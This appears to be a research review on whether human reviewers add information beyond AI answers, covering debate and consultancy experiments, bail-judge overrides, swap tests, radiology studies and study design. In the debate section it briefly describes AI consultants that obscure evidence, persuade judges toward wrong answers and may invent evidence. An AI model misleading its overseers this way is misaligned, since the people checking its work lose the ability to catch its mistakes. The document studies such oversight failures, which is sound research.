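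Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study, and two scored lower than almost all of those participants. The group is too small to establish the average precisely, but the result suggests how much independent confirmation an assisted judgment can lose. If these ten people's mistakes had been unrelated to GPT-4's, they would have agreed with it on about 62% of the questions, and the answers they agreed on would have been right 89% of the time. People and GPT-4 probably find some of the same questions difficult, so the true figure would be lower.

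Most worryingly, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident still after their research, even when the answer was wrong. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, includes participants' own explanations. One person had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be right. Another understood parts of a legal question but not enough to answer it, and went with GPT-4 because it was usually correct.

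Becoming surer after an unsuccessful search for mistakes can be reasonable. Suppose a person finds a contradiction in 40% of cases where the AI is wrong, and thinks they have found one in 10% of cases where it is right. If they find nothing, the odds that the AI is right should rise by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If they find something, the odds should fall to a quarter (0.1/0.4) of what they were. Across the cases where the AI is wrong, the average change in the logarithm of the odds should be

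0.6 × ln(1.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.25) = −0.31.

Recchia and colleagues measured confidence as the logarithm of the odds that an answer was correct. On this measure, any informative search lowers a person's confidence in a wrong answer on average, as long as the person correctly judges how often the search succeeds. Participants' average confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers rose after their research, so they must have misjudged what their searches could show.

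Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants may also have overestimated their chance of finding a mistake in an unfamiliar field, or the sources they found may have been misleading. Everyone in the main study saw GPT-4's answer before starting the research, so the experiment can't separate these causes. Whatever the cause, the research made participants more confident in mistakes they were supposed to catch.

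The participants did not simply adopt GPT-4's views, because their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right. GPT-4's suggestions for research didn't make them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Participants who received suggestions moved as far toward its wrong answers as those who didn't, but less far toward its right ones.

### Debates and advisers who are wrong half the time

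Before these studies, most experiments on supervising AI compared judges who heard a debate with judges who heard a single adviser. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI *debate* in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for opposing answers, and a person who knows less than they do decides which is right. Irving and colleagues hoped that true arguments would be easier to defend than false ones. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues introduced *consultancy* as a comparison, in which one adviser argues for an answer assigned by the experimenter, which is right half of the time.

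This convention makes accuracy a direct measure of how well judges tell good advice from bad. With r and w again the shares of right and wrong advice that a judge accepts, accuracy is

½r + ½(1 − w) = ½ + ½(r − w).

When half of the AI's answers are right, a judge who accepts right and wrong answers equally often, such as one who always defers, scores 50%. A score above 50% means that the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, although this may be because the judge already knew some of the answers. The even split also lets researchers measure the acceptance rates for right answers (r) and wrong answers (w) with equal precision, which is difficult when the AI is rarely wrong.

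*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three such studies from 2023 and 2024, which found that judges, some human and some language models, were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. Many of the human judges' errors with a consultant arose because it obscured the relevant evidence. Akbir Khan and colleagues also found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate. By the formula, w therefore rose more than r, so the additional persuasiveness mainly helped the consultant when it was wrong.

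According to Jain and colleagues, debate has helped when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. When researchers removed this difference in knowledge, the judge gained little, and more turns of debate didn't help.

Under the convention, a judge can also do better than deferring in an experiment but worse than deferring in practice. An adviser who is wrong half the time gives a judge no reason to defer, but people who use a good model know that it is usually right. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. In an experiment with equal numbers of each, this judge's accuracy is 70%, compared with 50% from deferring. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, the same judge's accuracy would be 78%, which is 12 points below the 90% from deferring. The judge might also check less when mistakes are rare, as in the experiments with planted errors.

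A model that argues for an assigned wrong answer may also behave differently from one that has made a mistake. It may argue badly because its training rewarded true answers, or it may invent evidence it would not otherwise have offered. Researchers can avoid both problems by having the model argue for the answer it would choose itself, which is called *open consultancy*. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a similar comparison for this reason, although it studies debate as a way to train models, not to help people.

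Open consultancy is much harder to beat. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared it with debate, using weak language models as judges, and found that debate had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy. Debate improved the judges' accuracy when the stronger model preferred the wrong answer but lowered it when the model preferred the right one. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no public test in which any method of supervision had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the adviser. In their own tests, conversations, opposing arguments and research suggestions did not beat it either, but these methods were simple, and they did not test a debate with several turns.

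*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person who decides whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. Its mathematical guarantee for such conversations depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 20% and 10%, for example, at most 30% of false claims should survive one round, and at most about 3% should survive three independent rounds. But if the model's explanation leads the person to make the same mistake in every round, the figure could stay at 30%. Experiments with people would have to measure these rates and test whether the rounds are independent.

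### Experiments from 2026

Human experiments on this kind of supervision have had mixed results in 2026. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, which the researchers chose so that neither the judges nor the AI supervisors would know the answers. The share of correct human judgments rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). On related subtopics, it rose from 50.6% to 58.4% (p = 1.0). The researchers describe this second increase as evidence that the benefit transfers, but the p-value does not support that claim.

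The gain on the main questions is encouraging because a debate gives judges no single answer to copy. But the gain is relative to the judges' own earlier beliefs, so it doesn't show that they did better than they would have by reading the model's preferred answer, the comparison Recchia and colleagues recommend.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items where a model had low confidence, the kind that hybridisation sends to humans. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised participants' accuracy by 17.4 points on items the model got right and by 5.3 points, which was not significant, on items it got wrong. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They had some ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but still adopted most of the wrong ones on items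 where the system relied on their judgment.

People did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, where reviewers working with the legal assistant generally outperformed both unassisted reviewers and the assistant alone, and caught most of its mistakes. However, they were checking court cases against a list of requirements and could compare the assistant's recommendations with the documents. This put them in a stronger position than a lay person judging whether GPT-4's answer to a surgical question is correct.

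The most detailed results in this area come from experiments with Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the results don't show how well people can supervise current systems. Repeating the experiments will also become more difficult. Jain and colleagues expect that experts will find it harder to supply correct answers as models improve, and that in some fields, such as moral reasoning, there may already be no good way to obtain them.

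## Decision records and statistical tests for added information

When experts can't supply the correct answers, researchers can sometimes use later outcomes instead. A court eventually learns whether a released defendant came back for trial, and a hospital learns whether a patient it sent home had to return. If the organisation also keeps records of the AI's answers and the staff's decisions, researchers can study what the staff added without running an experiment. These records cover real cases and their consequences, but nobody assigned the AI's help at random, so it is harder to establish why people decided as they did.

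### Counting and checking overrides

The simplest measure from such records is the override rate, the share of cases in which a person rejected the AI's answer. A rate near zero is hard to interpret. If an AI is right in 99% of cases, a reviewer who catches every mistake and a reviewer who rejects a random 1% of its answers both have an override rate of 1%.

These two reviewers differ in the accuracy of their overrides. When there are only two possible answers, an override is correct exactly when the AI was wrong. All of the careful reviewer's overrides are therefore correct, but only about 1% of the random reviewer's are, which is the AI's error rate.

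In the worked example, the AI's error rate is 20%, and 20% of the echo's overrides are correct. By comparison, 33% of the unassisted raters' disagreements and 60% of the discriminating rater's overrides are correct. Overrides carry information if they are correct more often than the AI is wrong, but they raise accuracy only if more than half of them are correct.

### Judges who override risk scores

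Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined how 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city overrode algorithmic recommendations, using records of 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Before each decision, the judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. The judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

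A lenient judge may override many recommendations to detain while agreeing with the algorithm about which defendants are riskiest. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, for example, they estimated the rate of missed court dates and rearrests if the court had instead released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge whose actual rate was higher was worse than the algorithm at ranking defendants by risk.

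Nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved if released, so the comparison has a selective labels problem. If anywhere from none to all of them would have committed misconduct, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random. For defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100% to estimate what the misconduct rate would have been if the court had released everyone below that score.

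On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random ones. These shares are more reliable than the figures for individual judges, which were generally too imprecise to show which judges were skilled.

Angelova and colleagues also tested whether the skilled judges had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They built a model that predicted judges' release decisions from the information available to both the judges and the algorithm. Skilled judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so their departures from it probably reflected useful knowledge. Less skilled judges did worse than the model of theirs, so their departures mostly added noise. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to defendants'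 mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

A judge who does worse than the algorithm may still add information, as the unassisted raters in the worked example do. The comparison also assumes that judges care only about preventing misconduct, which is the only aim the law allows them. Results were similar when the researchers changed the definition of misconduct or analyzed groups of defendants separately.

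The records also contain evidence that the algorithm influenced judges. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detain. Judges saw the risk score for new crimes only as a number from 1 to 6, and the recommendation changed between 5 and 6, so the drop combines the effects of the recommendation and the higher score.

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail records in which judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that recommendations reduce judges' liability for mistakes. If so, some judges follow the algorithm because it protects them, and their override rate reflects their incentives as well as their opinion of the case.

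### Swapping verdicts between similar cases

Override analysis needs an AI answer to compare with each decision. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a more general test of whether experts know anything that the recorded data leave out. Let X be the recorded features of a case, Y the outcome and H the expert's prediction. The null hypothesis is

Y is independent of H, given X.

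If the null hypothesis is true, the expert's prediction adds no information about the outcome beyond the recorded features X. If it is false, the expert has information that no algorithm could extract from X.

The test pairs cases with identical or nearly identical features, then swaps the expert's two predictions within each pair with probability one half, leaving the outcomes in place. Repeating this, usually about a thousand times, produces a collection of artificial datasets. If the expert used only the recorded features, either prediction could equally well have gone with either case, so the real predictions should fit the outcomes no better than those in the artificial datasets. The p-value is approximately the share of artificial datasets with fewer errors than the real one, with ties decided by a coin toss.

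Suppose a doctor predicts which of ten patients will deteriorate, and the patients form five pairs with identical records.

| Pair | Doctor's predictions | Outcomes | Change in errors after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worse, stable | Worse, stable | 2 more |
| 2 | Worse, stable | Worse, stable | 2 more |
| 3 | Worse, stable | Worse, stable | 2 more |
| 4 | Worse, stable | Stable, worse | 2 fewer |
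| 5 | Worse, worse | Worse, stable | None |

Only the four pairs with different predictions and different outcomes can affect the result. The doctor ordered the predictions correctly in three of them. Tossing a coin for each pair would get all four right with probability 1/16 and exactly three right with probability 4/16. Three right ties the doctor's score, so only half of its probability counts, which gives a p-value of 3/16, or about 19%. This is weak evidence that the doctor knew something beyond the records.

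Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency rooms with bleeding in the digestive tract between 2014 and 2018. Doctors can estimate these patients' risk with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which uses nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers counted a decision to hospitalise as a prediction of an adverse outcome, meaning urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of discharge.

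The physicians hospitalised 86% of the patients, but only about 42% of all patients had an adverse outcome, so the physicians' decisions were right 55% of the time. Hospitalising everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have included 98% of the patients with adverse outcomes, compared with 99% for the physicians. Judged by accuracy, the physicians added little beyond the score.

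| Pairs of patients | Physicians' decisions the right way round | Wrong way round | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |

The two patients in each of these pairs had identical values for the nine facts, so the physicians must have used other information to tell them apart. For example, they could have asked whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which increase the risk of severe bleeding but aren't part of the score.

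Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs could affect the result, mainly because the physicians hospitalised nearly everyone. The test would also have few useful pairs for a reviewer who almost never overrides an AI. It tests only whether any information was added, so a very large dataset can give a tiny p-value for an amount too small to matter.

Using more pairs gives the test more power but forces researchers to match less similar cases. With L pairs and K artificial datasets, Alur and colleagues prove that

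chance of a false alarm ≤ α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1),

where α is the chosen significance level. The quantity ε measures how far the worst-matched pair is from a fair coin toss, and is zero when the paired cases are identical. If one arrangement of the predictions had a 50.1% chance instead of 50%, ε would be 0.001, and with 100 pairs the middle term could reach 9.5 percentage points. This is a worst-case limit, but the danger is real. If a patient with slightly lower haemoglobin is both more likely to be hospitalised and more likely to deteriorate, a physician who looks only at the recorded haemoglobin can seem to have private knowledge.

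The emergency-room result has another possible explanation. Some hospitalised patients may have received urgent treatment that they would not have received at home, so the physician's decision may have helped cause the outcome it appeared to predict. Alur and colleagues reduced this risk by counting readmissions, and note that a separate specialist usually decided on treatment. They acknowledge that the test doesn't account for decisions that affect outcomes.

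### Cases that algorithms cannot tell apart

No two chest X-rays are identical, so there is no exact match to swap. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead form groups of cases that a chosen set of algorithms can't tell apart. Within a group, the prediction f(X) of every algorithm in the set must be almost unrelated to the outcome:

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α,

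where α is now a small tolerance. If a person's verdict H still varies with the outcome inside the group, it carries information that none of the algorithms captured. The researchers then predict the outcome from the verdict with a straight line fitted separately in each group. They prove that this prediction has a mean squared error at least 4Cov(Y, H)² − 2α lower than that of any algorithm in the set.

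In a test of this method, eight algorithms and three radiologists checked 500 chest X-rays for a partly or fully collapsed lung. A majority vote of five other radiologists served as the truth. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. But all eight algorithms gave a positive result for 148 of the patients. Calculated from the reported rates, 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not, and the radiologists could tell some of them apart.

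| Reader | Agreed with the algorithms when they were right | Agreed when they were wrong | Correct out of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 57.1% | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 52.4% | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 81.0% | 107 |
| Always accepting the algorithms | 100% | 100% | 106 |

All three radiologists accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, so their verdicts added information. Replacing the algorithms' answers with theirs would have gained at most one correct diagnosis in this group. Their disagreements would be more useful for choosing which patients to examine again. Radiologist 1 disputed 35 of the 148 diagnoses, and rechecking those would have caught 18 of the algorithms' 42 mistakes.

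The diagnoses treated as true here came from other radiologists. If radiologists share a convention about borderline images that the algorithms didn't learn, the test counts agreement with it as added information, whether or not the convention reflects the state of the patient's lung.

### Decisions meant to change the outcome

A college adviser who helps a struggling student is trying to change the student's outcome, not predict it. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the swap test to such decisions using records from Georgia State University. Advisers there used software that flagged students at academic risk, and logged which of 20 kinds of help they gave at each meeting. The analysis covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings over four years.

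The researchers paired students with similar characteristics at enrolment and swapped their records of whether they had received a particular kind of help. They tested whether the real records were more closely related to high grades, or to returning the next term, than the swapped records were. They also looked for links with bad outcomes, because advisers who find the students in most trouble will often help people who go on to get low grades.

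Five kinds of help passed the test after a correction for the number of tests. Developing a degree plan was associated with higher grades, and recommending a schedule was associated with returning the next term. Correcting a schedule, discussing problems with progress and scheduling an appointment were associated with lower grades. These five kinds of help account for 5,615 of the 8,385 actions analyzed, from which Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two thirds of the advisers' actions were potentially "expertly targeted". This estimate counts every use of those five kinds of help, so it doesn't measure how many students received well-chosen help.

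Schechtman and colleagues define an expertly targeted action as one that helps the student, that the adviser chose because of information unavailable to the algorithm, and that helps more because of this information. They prove that nobody can establish all of this from the recorded features, actions and outcomes alone, because a process with expertise and one without it can produce identical records. For example, students who ask for help with next term's schedule probably already intend to return, so scheduling help would be associated with returning even if it had no effect.

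The researchers therefore read the advisers' notes, which described students' money problems, career goals and personal circumstances. In one example based on a real case, a student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk long distances, and the adviser found classes in nearby rooms. The notes are convincing evidence that advisers used information the software lacked, but they don't show how often using it improved a student's grades.

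False positives can also arise for a simpler reason. The researchers didn't have the software's past risk predictions, so they used characteristics recorded at enrolment instead. An adviser who reacted to a student's poor grades last term could therefore seem to have private knowledge, even though the university's computers held the same grades.

### Applying the tests to assisted judgments

Researchers can test assisted judgments by including the AI's output among the recorded features. Alur and colleagues' 2023 paper mentions the special case in which the only recorded feature is an algorithm's prediction. The null hypothesis is then that the person's verdict adds no information beyond that prediction. To test it, researchers pair items on which the AI gave the same answer with the same confidence, and swap the person's verdicts within each pair.

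Suppose a log contains 2,000 items like those in the worked example, grouped into 1,000 pairs in which the AI gave the same answer to both items. The AI will be right on one item and wrong on the other in about 320 pairs. In these pairs, the verdicts are the right way round if the person accepted the AI's answer on the item where it was right and rejected it on the item where it was wrong. The table gives the expected counts for four raters, including the indiscriminate rater from the earlier comparison of reliance scores, who switches to the AI's answer on a random 60% of disagreements.

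| Rater | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Pairs the right way round | Pairs the wrong way round | Odds ratio | Gain in payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 75% | 50% | 120 | 40 | 3.0 | 0.008 |
| Unassisted, then switches on 60% of disagreements | 90% | 80% | 58 | 26 | 2.25 | 0.002 |
| Echo | 95% | 95% | 15 | 15 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Discriminating | 90% | 40% | 173 | 13 | 13.5 | 0.040 |

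The echo's verdicts fall the right way round no more often than the wrong way, so the test detects no added information. The rater who switches would pass easily, since a split of 58 to 26 is very unlikely by chance. But seeing the AI's answers raised this rater's acceptance of wrong ones from 50% to 80%. Passing the test therefore shows that some of the person's own information survived, but not that the AI had no influence on the verdict. Only a comparison with unassisted verdicts can show how much of that information was lost.

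Failing the test doesn't show that a person is ignorant either. If a rater knows something useful but sensibly defers to a more accurate AI on every item, the records will contain no evidence of that knowledge.

A regression of the outcome on both verdicts answers the same question and also measures the strength of the relationship. For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers can fit

log odds of Y = b₀ + b₁A + b₂H1,

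where A is the AI's answer and H1 is the assisted judgment, each coded as 0 or 1. If b₂ is zero, the person adds nothing. Raising e to the power b₂ gives the odds ratio in the table, which in terms of the acceptance rates for right answers (r) and wrong answers (w) is

r(1 − w) / [w(1 − r)].

The regression uses every item instead of only the informative pairs, but it depends on including the AI's whole output in the right form. In the earlier example of a rater who accepts every high-confidence answer and tosses a coin for the others, the odds ratio is 3.5 if the regression includes only the AI's answer, but 1 if it also includes the confidence level. If confidence is on a continuous scale, a regression that assumes a straight-line relationship may attribute to the person information that was already in the score. The swap test avoids this assumption, but it needs close matches, and Alur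 and colleagues acknowledge that it works poorly when cases have many features.

### Putting a value on the information

The value of the person's verdict to somebody who already has the AI's answer, v(H | A), measures how much the verdict could improve decisions. A large odds ratio doesn't show this. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) defines the same quantity as a gain in payoff, and *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate it from records. Researchers fit one model that predicts the outcome from the AI's answers and another that also uses the person's verdicts, choose the best decision under each, and average the difference in payoff. They have to test the models on data that wasn't used to fit them, since a flexible model can fit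 chance patterns in the verdicts, which would then be mistaken for knowledge.

The last column of the table uses a payoff of 1 − (outcome − stated probability)². In the worked example, someone who knows only the AI's answer can expect a payoff of 0.840, compared with 0.750 for someone with no information. Also knowing the discriminating rater's verdict raises the expected payoff to 0.880. The indiscriminate rater becomes more accurate by switching, but this rater's verdicts lose about two thirds of the information they added to the AI's answer.

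Guo and colleagues applied their approach to an experiment in which people estimated the probability that a video was fake, saw an AI's prediction and could revise their estimate. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value available from all the recorded information, and people's first estimates contained about 15%. Their revised estimates contained about 30%, less than half of what they would have reached by copying the AI. These percentages measure the total information in the estimates and predictions. To find how much of the information in people's estimates wasn't already in the AI's predictions, researchers would need to calculate v(H | A).

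They also compared radiologists' written reports with five image models, using blood test results as the outcome. The models added value to the reports, and the reports did the same for every model. Blood tests don't depend on how radiologists read images, so this comparison avoids the problem of shared conventions that affected the study of collapsed lungs.

The measure assumes that somebody uses the information perfectly, so it is an upper limit on what an organisation could gain from its staff's verdicts. If the organisation records the person's verdict as final, it may gain nothing.

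### Missing outcomes, routing and unrecorded information

All of these methods need outcomes, but organisations often check outcomes selectively. Suppose a company investigates only the cases in which its staff override the AI, and assumes that every accepted answer was right. In the worked example, the echo accepts 95 answers, 19 of them wrong, and overrides five, one of them correctly. The company would count all 95 accepted answers as right and conclude that the AI made only one mistake, which the echo caught. A statistical test on these records could find added information where there is none.

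The way an organisation assigns cases can also be mistaken for expertise. Suppose a nurse sends the sicker-looking patients to a doctor who hospitalises everybody and the others to a doctor who sends everybody home. Among patients with identical records, those who were hospitalised will do worse, so the doctors' decisions will pass the swap test even though all the information came from the nurse. Comparing cases handled by the same doctor would remove the effect here. If an AI assigns the cases, researchers need a record of the score it used.

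The log can leave out features that only the person saw, such as a patient's answer to a question, because the tests are meant to detect their influence. But if it leaves out something the AI displayed, such as a warning or a confidence score, the tests count the AI's information as the person's. Leaving out the AI's version causes a similar problem. Amin and colleagues treat successive versions of an AI as different signals with different value. If an update makes the AI more accurate and reviewers start to accept more of its answers, a log without the version will make the reviewers look better at recognising right answers than they are.

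A missing unassisted comparison is the hardest gap to fill afterwards, because no statistical adjustment can recover a verdict that a person never gave. Accidents sometimes help, as in the bail records that Albright used. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used a glitch in a tool that scores calls to a child-maltreatment hotline to study whether staff were more likely to override the tool when it misestimated the risk. If such a glitch affects easy and hard calls alike, researchers can treat it as a planted error in real work and compare how often staff accept right and wrong scores. That comparison still doesn't show what staff would have decided without seeing a score.

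## How to design a study that can tell added information from echo

Records seldom show what staff would have decided without the AI, but researchers can collect those verdicts if they plan a study in advance. No single comparison separates added information from echo, because each leaves some other explanation open. Combining five conditions, or *arms*, on items with known correct answers rules out most of these explanations.

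| Arm | Rival explanation it rules out | What researchers lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Assisted raters did well only by copying a good AI | The deference baseline |
| People alone | Raters gave the AI's answers because they would have reached them anyway | Any measure of over-reliance, or of the information people lose through assistance |
| People with the AI's real output | Raters respond to artificial mistakes differently from real ones | An estimate of what the verdicts are worth in ordinary use |
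| People with some planted errors | Raters followed wrong suggestions because those items were hard | The pull of a suggestion on items of equal difficulty |
| People with the AI's evidence but no verdict | The AI's evidence, and not its answer, helped or misled raters | A way to tell learning from deference |

The AI-alone arm needs no raters. Researchers run the AI once on every item and show people the saved output, so the deference baseline describes the same answers people saw. In the planted-error arm, they replace the AI's suggestions with wrong ones on a random fifth of the items it got right, chosen separately for each rater. No arm asks raters for an answer before they see the AI's suggestion, because committing to one changes how people respond to the AI.

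Some studies already combine several arms. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy* describes a plan to test fracture detection by the BoneView AI tool alone, clinicians alone, and clinicians using the tool. One stated aim is to find out whether clinicians make more mistakes when the AI is wrong.

### Rotating people and items

Radiology has a well-established method for assigning raters to items. In a *multi-reader, multi-case* study, several readers judge a large set of images with and without software assistance, which lets researchers separate the software's effect from differences between readers and between images. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes a fully crossed version, in which every reader judges every image, and split-plot versions, in which each reader judges only some of the images.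 Readers who judge an image twice may remember it, so researchers often leave at least a month between the readings.

A gap between sessions does not remove the effects of order. In both *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI*, on tears in the wall of the aorta, and *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies*, three readers judged every scan or X-ray alone, then judged them all again with AI a month later. If the AI adds t points to their accuracy and all other changes between sessions, such as practice, add s points, the measured gain is t + s.

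In a *crossover* design, half of the images start with AI and half without, and the halves swap in the second session. If readers score u points alone in the first session, the averages are

without AI: ½u + ½(u + s) = u + s/2,

with AI: ½(u + t) + ½(u + t + s) = u + t + s/2.

The difference is t, so the session effect cancels. It would not cancel if using the AI changed how people later worked without it.

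A five-arm study could avoid memory effects by having each person judge each item only once. For example, 60 people could judge 150 items in three blocks of 50, working alone on one block, with the AI's real output on another, and with only its evidence on the third. Ten people would take each of the six possible orders. Researchers could check for spillover by comparing people who worked alone first with those who worked alone later. A separate group of 60 would judge the items with planted errors, because anyone who noticed a planted error might distrust the AI in the other blocks. Researchers would also have to keep people from using chatbots in the unassisted blocks.

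This saving limits how many of the AI's mistakes the study can include. If the AI is wrong on 20% of items, the 150 items include only 30 mistakes, however many people rate them. Where correct answers are easy to obtain, researchers should use several sets of 150.

### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. For some of these products, including those that look for breast cancer on mammograms, makers must show that the device improves readers' performance. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives nonbinding recommendations for how to do so. They do not cover software that diagnoses a finding or sorts patients by urgency.

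The FDA recommends a multi-reader, multi-case study, usually with a comparison arm in which readers work without the software. Makers should fix the statistical analysis in advance and report confidence intervals that reflect differences among readers and cases. The experts who establish the correct answers should not also be readers. If readers judge the same cases more than once, the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions.

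It also discusses studies in which readers judge an image alone and then immediately see the software's marks. Readers who know that help is coming may report too little the first time, which would exaggerate the software's benefit. One remedy is to end a random share of the cases after the unaided reading, without telling readers which ones until they have answered. Researchers could use the same method in any experiment where raters judge first and then see the AI's output.

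The recommended results include overall performance and performance by factors such as lesion size, but not by whether the software was right. A device that led its readers to just repeat its answers could therefore still show the required improvement, as the echo in the worked example would.

The FDA's website still listed the 2022 document as final in July 2026. In a broader draft on AI-enabled devices from January 2025, the FDA describes validation as including whether a device works safely and effectively "as utilized by users", and asks makers to identify which version of the model they tested. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing this guidance is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

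### The analysis and how to read the results

One equation can hold much of the analysis. Let R be 1 for an item the AI gets right and 0 for one it gets wrong, and let S be 1 if the rater saw the AI's output and 0 if the rater worked alone. Then

log odds that the rater gives the AI's answer = a + bR + cS + dRS,

plus a term for each rater and each item, because some people are more skilled and some items are harder.

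The coefficient b measures how much more often unassisted raters give the AI's answer when it is right than when it is wrong. A positive c means that seeing the output made raters accept more of the AI's wrong answers, which is over-reliance when there are two possible answers. The sum b + d measures how well assisted raters tell right answers from wrong ones. To keep the AI's own information out of this sum, researchers must also include its confidence score, both alone and multiplied by S.

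Researchers subtract the AI's accuracy from the assisted raters' accuracy on the same items to see whether the raters did better than they would have by always accepting the AI's answer. They then use the errors planted in the AI's suggestions to calculate how much a suggestion sways raters' judgments.

The table applies these measures to the worked example, where b is 1.1. The pull for the first two patterns assumes that planted errors fool people as often as real ones do.

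| Pattern | Correct when the AI is right | Correct when the AI is wrong | Overall accuracy | Pull of a suggestion | c | b + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added information | 90% | 60% | 84% | 30 points | −0.4 | 2.6 |
| Echo | 95% | 5% | 77% | 90 points | 2.9 | 0 |
| Partial copying | 90% | 20% | 76% | 60 points | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Ignoring the AI | 75% | 50% | 70% | 0 points | 0 | 1.1 |

Raters add information if b + d is reliably above zero among items with the same confidence score. The raters in the third row, who switch to the AI's answer on a random 60% of disagreements, pass this test. But their d is negative, which means that assistance has caused them to lose information.

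Echo combines a sum near zero with a strong pull. A non-significant result doesn't establish echo, because a small study would often miss a real difference. Researchers should instead choose a margin in advance, such as five percentage points, and conclude that raters echo the AI only if the whole confidence interval for the difference between the two acceptance rates lies within that margin of zero. With 60 raters who each judge 50 items in an arm and accept 95% of answers, the interval would extend about three percentage points either way.

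Raters who ignore the AI have pull and c values near zero, and they do as well as unassisted raters on both kinds of item.

The evidence-only arm helps to explain a harmful result. Raters who see the AI's full output may do worse than unassisted raters on the cases the AI gets wrong. If raters who see only its evidence do no worse than unassisted raters on those cases, the AI's answer and reasoning caused the harm, and the organisation could try hiding them. If both groups do worse, the evidence is misleading too.

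### How many ratings the study needs

The number of AI mistakes in the study usually determines its size. Suppose unassisted raters are right on 50% of the items the AI gets wrong, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% at the 5% significance level. Each arm then needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

ratings of items the AI gets wrong. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the significance level and the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a fall of only five points would take about 1,560 ratings, four times as many.

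If researchers don't select items by whether the AI got them wrong, the required sample size is 385 divided by the share of items the AI gets wrong. The last column of the table adjusts for repeated ratings by the same people.

| Items the AI gets wrong | Ratings per arm, if all are independent | Ratings per arm, if each person rates ten AI mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,900 | 2,800 |
| 5% | 7,700 | 11,200 |
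| 2% | 19,000 | 27,900 |

Repeated ratings raise the figures because someone who trusts the AI too much on one item will probably do so on the next. Ten ratings from one person therefore carry less information than ten ratings from ten people. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of AI mistakes each person rates and ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. With ten mistakes each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so each arm needs about 560 ratings of AI mistakes, from 56 people.

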